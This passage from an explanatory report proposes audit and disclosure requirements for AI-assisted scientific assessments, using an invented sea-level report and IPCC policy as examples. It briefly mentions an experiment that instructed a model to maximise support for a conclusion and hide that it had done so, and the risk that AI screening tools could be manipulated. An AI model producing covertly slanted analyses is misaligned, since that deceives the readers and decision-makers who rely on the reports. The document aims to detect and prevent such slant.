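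Intent is even harder to establish. A sentence doubting the risk shows that the client may have influenced the result, but the board might sincerely believe that earlier reports exaggerated. The consultancy could also have added instructions that the client never saw. An order like the one Bertran and colleagues tested, to maximise support and not mention it, would be strong evidence of intent, but few people who wanted a distorted report would hand over a log containing one. Without such a log, the auditor would need emails, contracts or witnesses. The port authority doesn't need to know who was to blame to decide the height of the quay, which depends on the sea level.

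### What to require before publication

Better records would have removed much of this uncertainty. The table lists five requirements, what each could have revealed about the invented report, and how someone could evade each requirement.

| Requirement | What it could have revealed | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the verdict rule before the analysis | The 1.5 mm threshold came after the trends | Ignore the rule in the conclusion |
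| Disclose all prompts, the exact model version and the settings | Whether the client had expressed doubt | Discuss the draft by phone and edit it by hand |
| Log every run, including abandoned ones | Eleven discarded trends, and any earlier reports | Use a second account |
| Repeat the work with another provider's model | Whether a different system also drops the readings since 2016 | Pick a model known to agree |
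| Keep null and unwelcome results | The higher trends | Bury them in an appendix |

A verdict rule gave little protection in the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues because nobody enforced it. Publishers could require authors to deposit the rule with an outside registry, which would record the date, and to quote the rule next to the verdict.

Logging is probably the most valuable requirement, since logs and code raised an AI reviewer's accuracy from about 50% to 74% in tests by Luo and colleagues. The logs have to cover every run on the question, or a client can still pick the finished report it prefers.

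Repeating the analysis with a second provider's model is most useful when the results disagree, because readers then know that the conclusion depends on which model was used.

Null results should be reported with their confidence intervals, so that readers don't mistake "no significant change" for "no change". To counter the literature's bias toward positive findings, Chauhan proposes null-result databases for AI systems, evaluation metrics that account for retractions, and mandatory disclosure of training text. The disclosure requirement would apply to developers and would do little to help audit a single report, because training text is a poor guide to which way a particular answer will lean.

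### What publishers and assessment bodies require

Existing rules mostly concern whether authors used AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, rules out AI authors and asks people to disclose which tools they used and how. The machine-learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model in papers for its 2026 meeting. Neither rule calls for a log of discarded analyses, so a paper could comply with both and still report only the lowest of twelve trends.

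Some assessment bodies go further and restrict what AI may do. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the Panel has not endorsed, describes two sets of rules. For the latest *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme required experts to draft all text and graphics themselves. Any use of generative AI had to be approved by the agency beforehand and publicly disclosed.

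The other rules apply to the IPCC's Special Report on Climate Change and Cities. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising datasets if they document and verify the work. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must submit a declaration of AI use, and support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism.

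These rules protect the IPCC's wording better than its selection of evidence. A search tool influences which studies the authors see, and declaring its use doesn't show which studies it ranked too low for anyone to read. The IPCC briefing raises the question of whether bad actors could manipulate screening systems to promote poor papers or suppress important ones. It also leaves open how to keep an audit trail that outsiders can follow, how to reproduce a 2026 finding in 2029, and what to do if a provider withdraws a model partway through an assessment.

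The briefing claims that AI cannot judge a study's rigour or assign confidence levels, and that incremental improvements won't change this. This goes further than its evidence supports, since overconfidence in existing models doesn't prove a permanent limit. A better reason for leaving confidence levels to people is that a report's authors have to defend them to reviewers and governments.

### The IPCC's choices

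A complete ban on AI would make it harder for scientific assessments to keep up with the volume of research. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) cites evidence that the studies in the IPCC's first assessment amounted to about 60% of the indexed climate literature, compared with about 15% in its sixth. Some of that fall may reflect stricter selection, but authors working without search tools could easily miss important findings.

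Al Khourdajie describes two roles for the IPCC. As a "producer", it would run validated AI tools itself, for example to screen papers or map the literature, but would leave the synthesis to people. It would need written protocols for choosing tools, recording their settings and evaluating their output. As an "assessor", it would judge AI-made analyses that other researchers have published. The assessor role is harder to avoid, because banning AI from the IPCC's drafting doesn't keep AI-written work out of journals. IPCC authors would need the skills to audit such work, and Al Khourdajie warns that access to tools and expertise is unequal.

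In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues explore how public attitudes could change these choices. They present four scenarios as thought experiments, not predictions. An earlier version, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists all four authors as holding posts in the current IPCC assessment, so they know the institution well but aren't outside observers.

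| Scenario | Trust in AI | How people use it | Problem for the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | AI agents search, draft and update | Machines appear to be the real authors |
| Superior truth machine | High | People direct the tools | Rival AI-written versions of IPCC reports |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | People direct the tools | Restrictions look like gatekeeping by rich countries |
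| Public backlash | Low | Heavy automation | Any use of AI damages the report's credibility |

The second scenario is the most relevant to slant. Groups with an agenda could use AI to produce "shadow versions" of an IPCC report from the same literature, then claim that the IPCC had ignored a better analysis. The Grok 3 paper was a crude forerunner, since its promoters also presented a contested conclusion as an impartial machine's verdict. Buck and colleagues argue that if shadow reports are inevitable, a restrictive policy on AI can't be sustained. That doesn't quite follow, because the IPCC could audit a rival report without using AI to write its own.

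Buck and colleagues expect the IPCC to settle somewhere between banning AI and requiring it. Their options include criteria for comparing AI-assisted assessments with traditional ones, licences for outside tools that use IPCC content, and an official chatbot. They also suggest a curated dataset of key IPCC statements with their confidence language. Auditors could also use it to check a report against the exact statement and its confidence rating. A chatbot seems riskier because it could give two policymakers different answers to the same question.

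A comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of the IPCC's member governments, which have struggled to agree on much simpler matters. In February 2025 they approved a workshop on using technologies such as AI in assessments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The workshop took place a year later and produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider, according to the University of Reading's *IPCC Workshops Impact Report*. In March 2026 the IPCC postponed a review of its principles and procedures to future sessions.

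The IPCC's October session in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on a budget or, for the sixth time, on a timeline for the next reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Those were the only two items on the agenda for the resumed session in December (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). Governments agreed the 2027 budget but deferred the timeline again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

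Formal rules for the whole IPCC therefore seem unlikely anytime soon. The Cities report offers a quicker route, because the working groups' co-chairs and support staff wrote its AI rules as guidance for a single report. They plan to incorporate the workshop's recommendations as far as possible.

### Objections to audits and disclosure

Even small groups can afford to keep records, since saving prompts and logs costs almost nothing and an AI judge can read a long log for about a dollar. Human checking is more expensive because it takes nearly seven hours for 40 claims. It makes sense to ask everyone for records and keep full audits for reports that guide large decisions, such as a port's plan to build a container terminal, where the organization can pay for the checking.

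A ban on AI could burden small groups more than disclosure would. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more to write them. Disclosure rules would let these researchers keep using AI for translation and editing.

If the data are confidential, publishers can let an independent auditor read the logs under a confidentiality agreement, and release only the prompts and a digital fingerprint of the log. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the file later. It can't prove that the original log was complete. Sending private data to a second provider may break data protection law. A model with downloadable weights, run on the publisher's own computers, would avoid that problem and still be available for later audits.

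Officials could use the rules to suppress unpopular findings, and this risk is serious. They could demand logs only from researchers whose conclusions they dislike, or ask for caveats at only one end of a range. The best protection is to apply the same requirements whatever a report concludes, select reports for audit at random, and publish the audit beside the report instead of blocking publication. Readers could then judge a well-supported minority view for themselves. These safeguards depend on the body that enforces them, and there is no good technical way to stop a government determined to apply its rules selectively.

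*The audit may be slanted too.* An auditor chooses the standard, the list of omissions and the personas, so auditors should meet the same requirements as publishers. They should write down their rules before they start, keep their logs and report findings that favour the other side.

It also helps to test the auditor with a mirrored report, one that departs from the reference standard by a similar amount in the opposite direction. An auditor who condemns the port report's 0.30 m should be about equally critical of a report that gives 1.01 m as the "expected rise". This test can reveal that an auditor treats the two directions differently, but not that the reference standard was badly chosen, so auditors should publish enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit with a different one.
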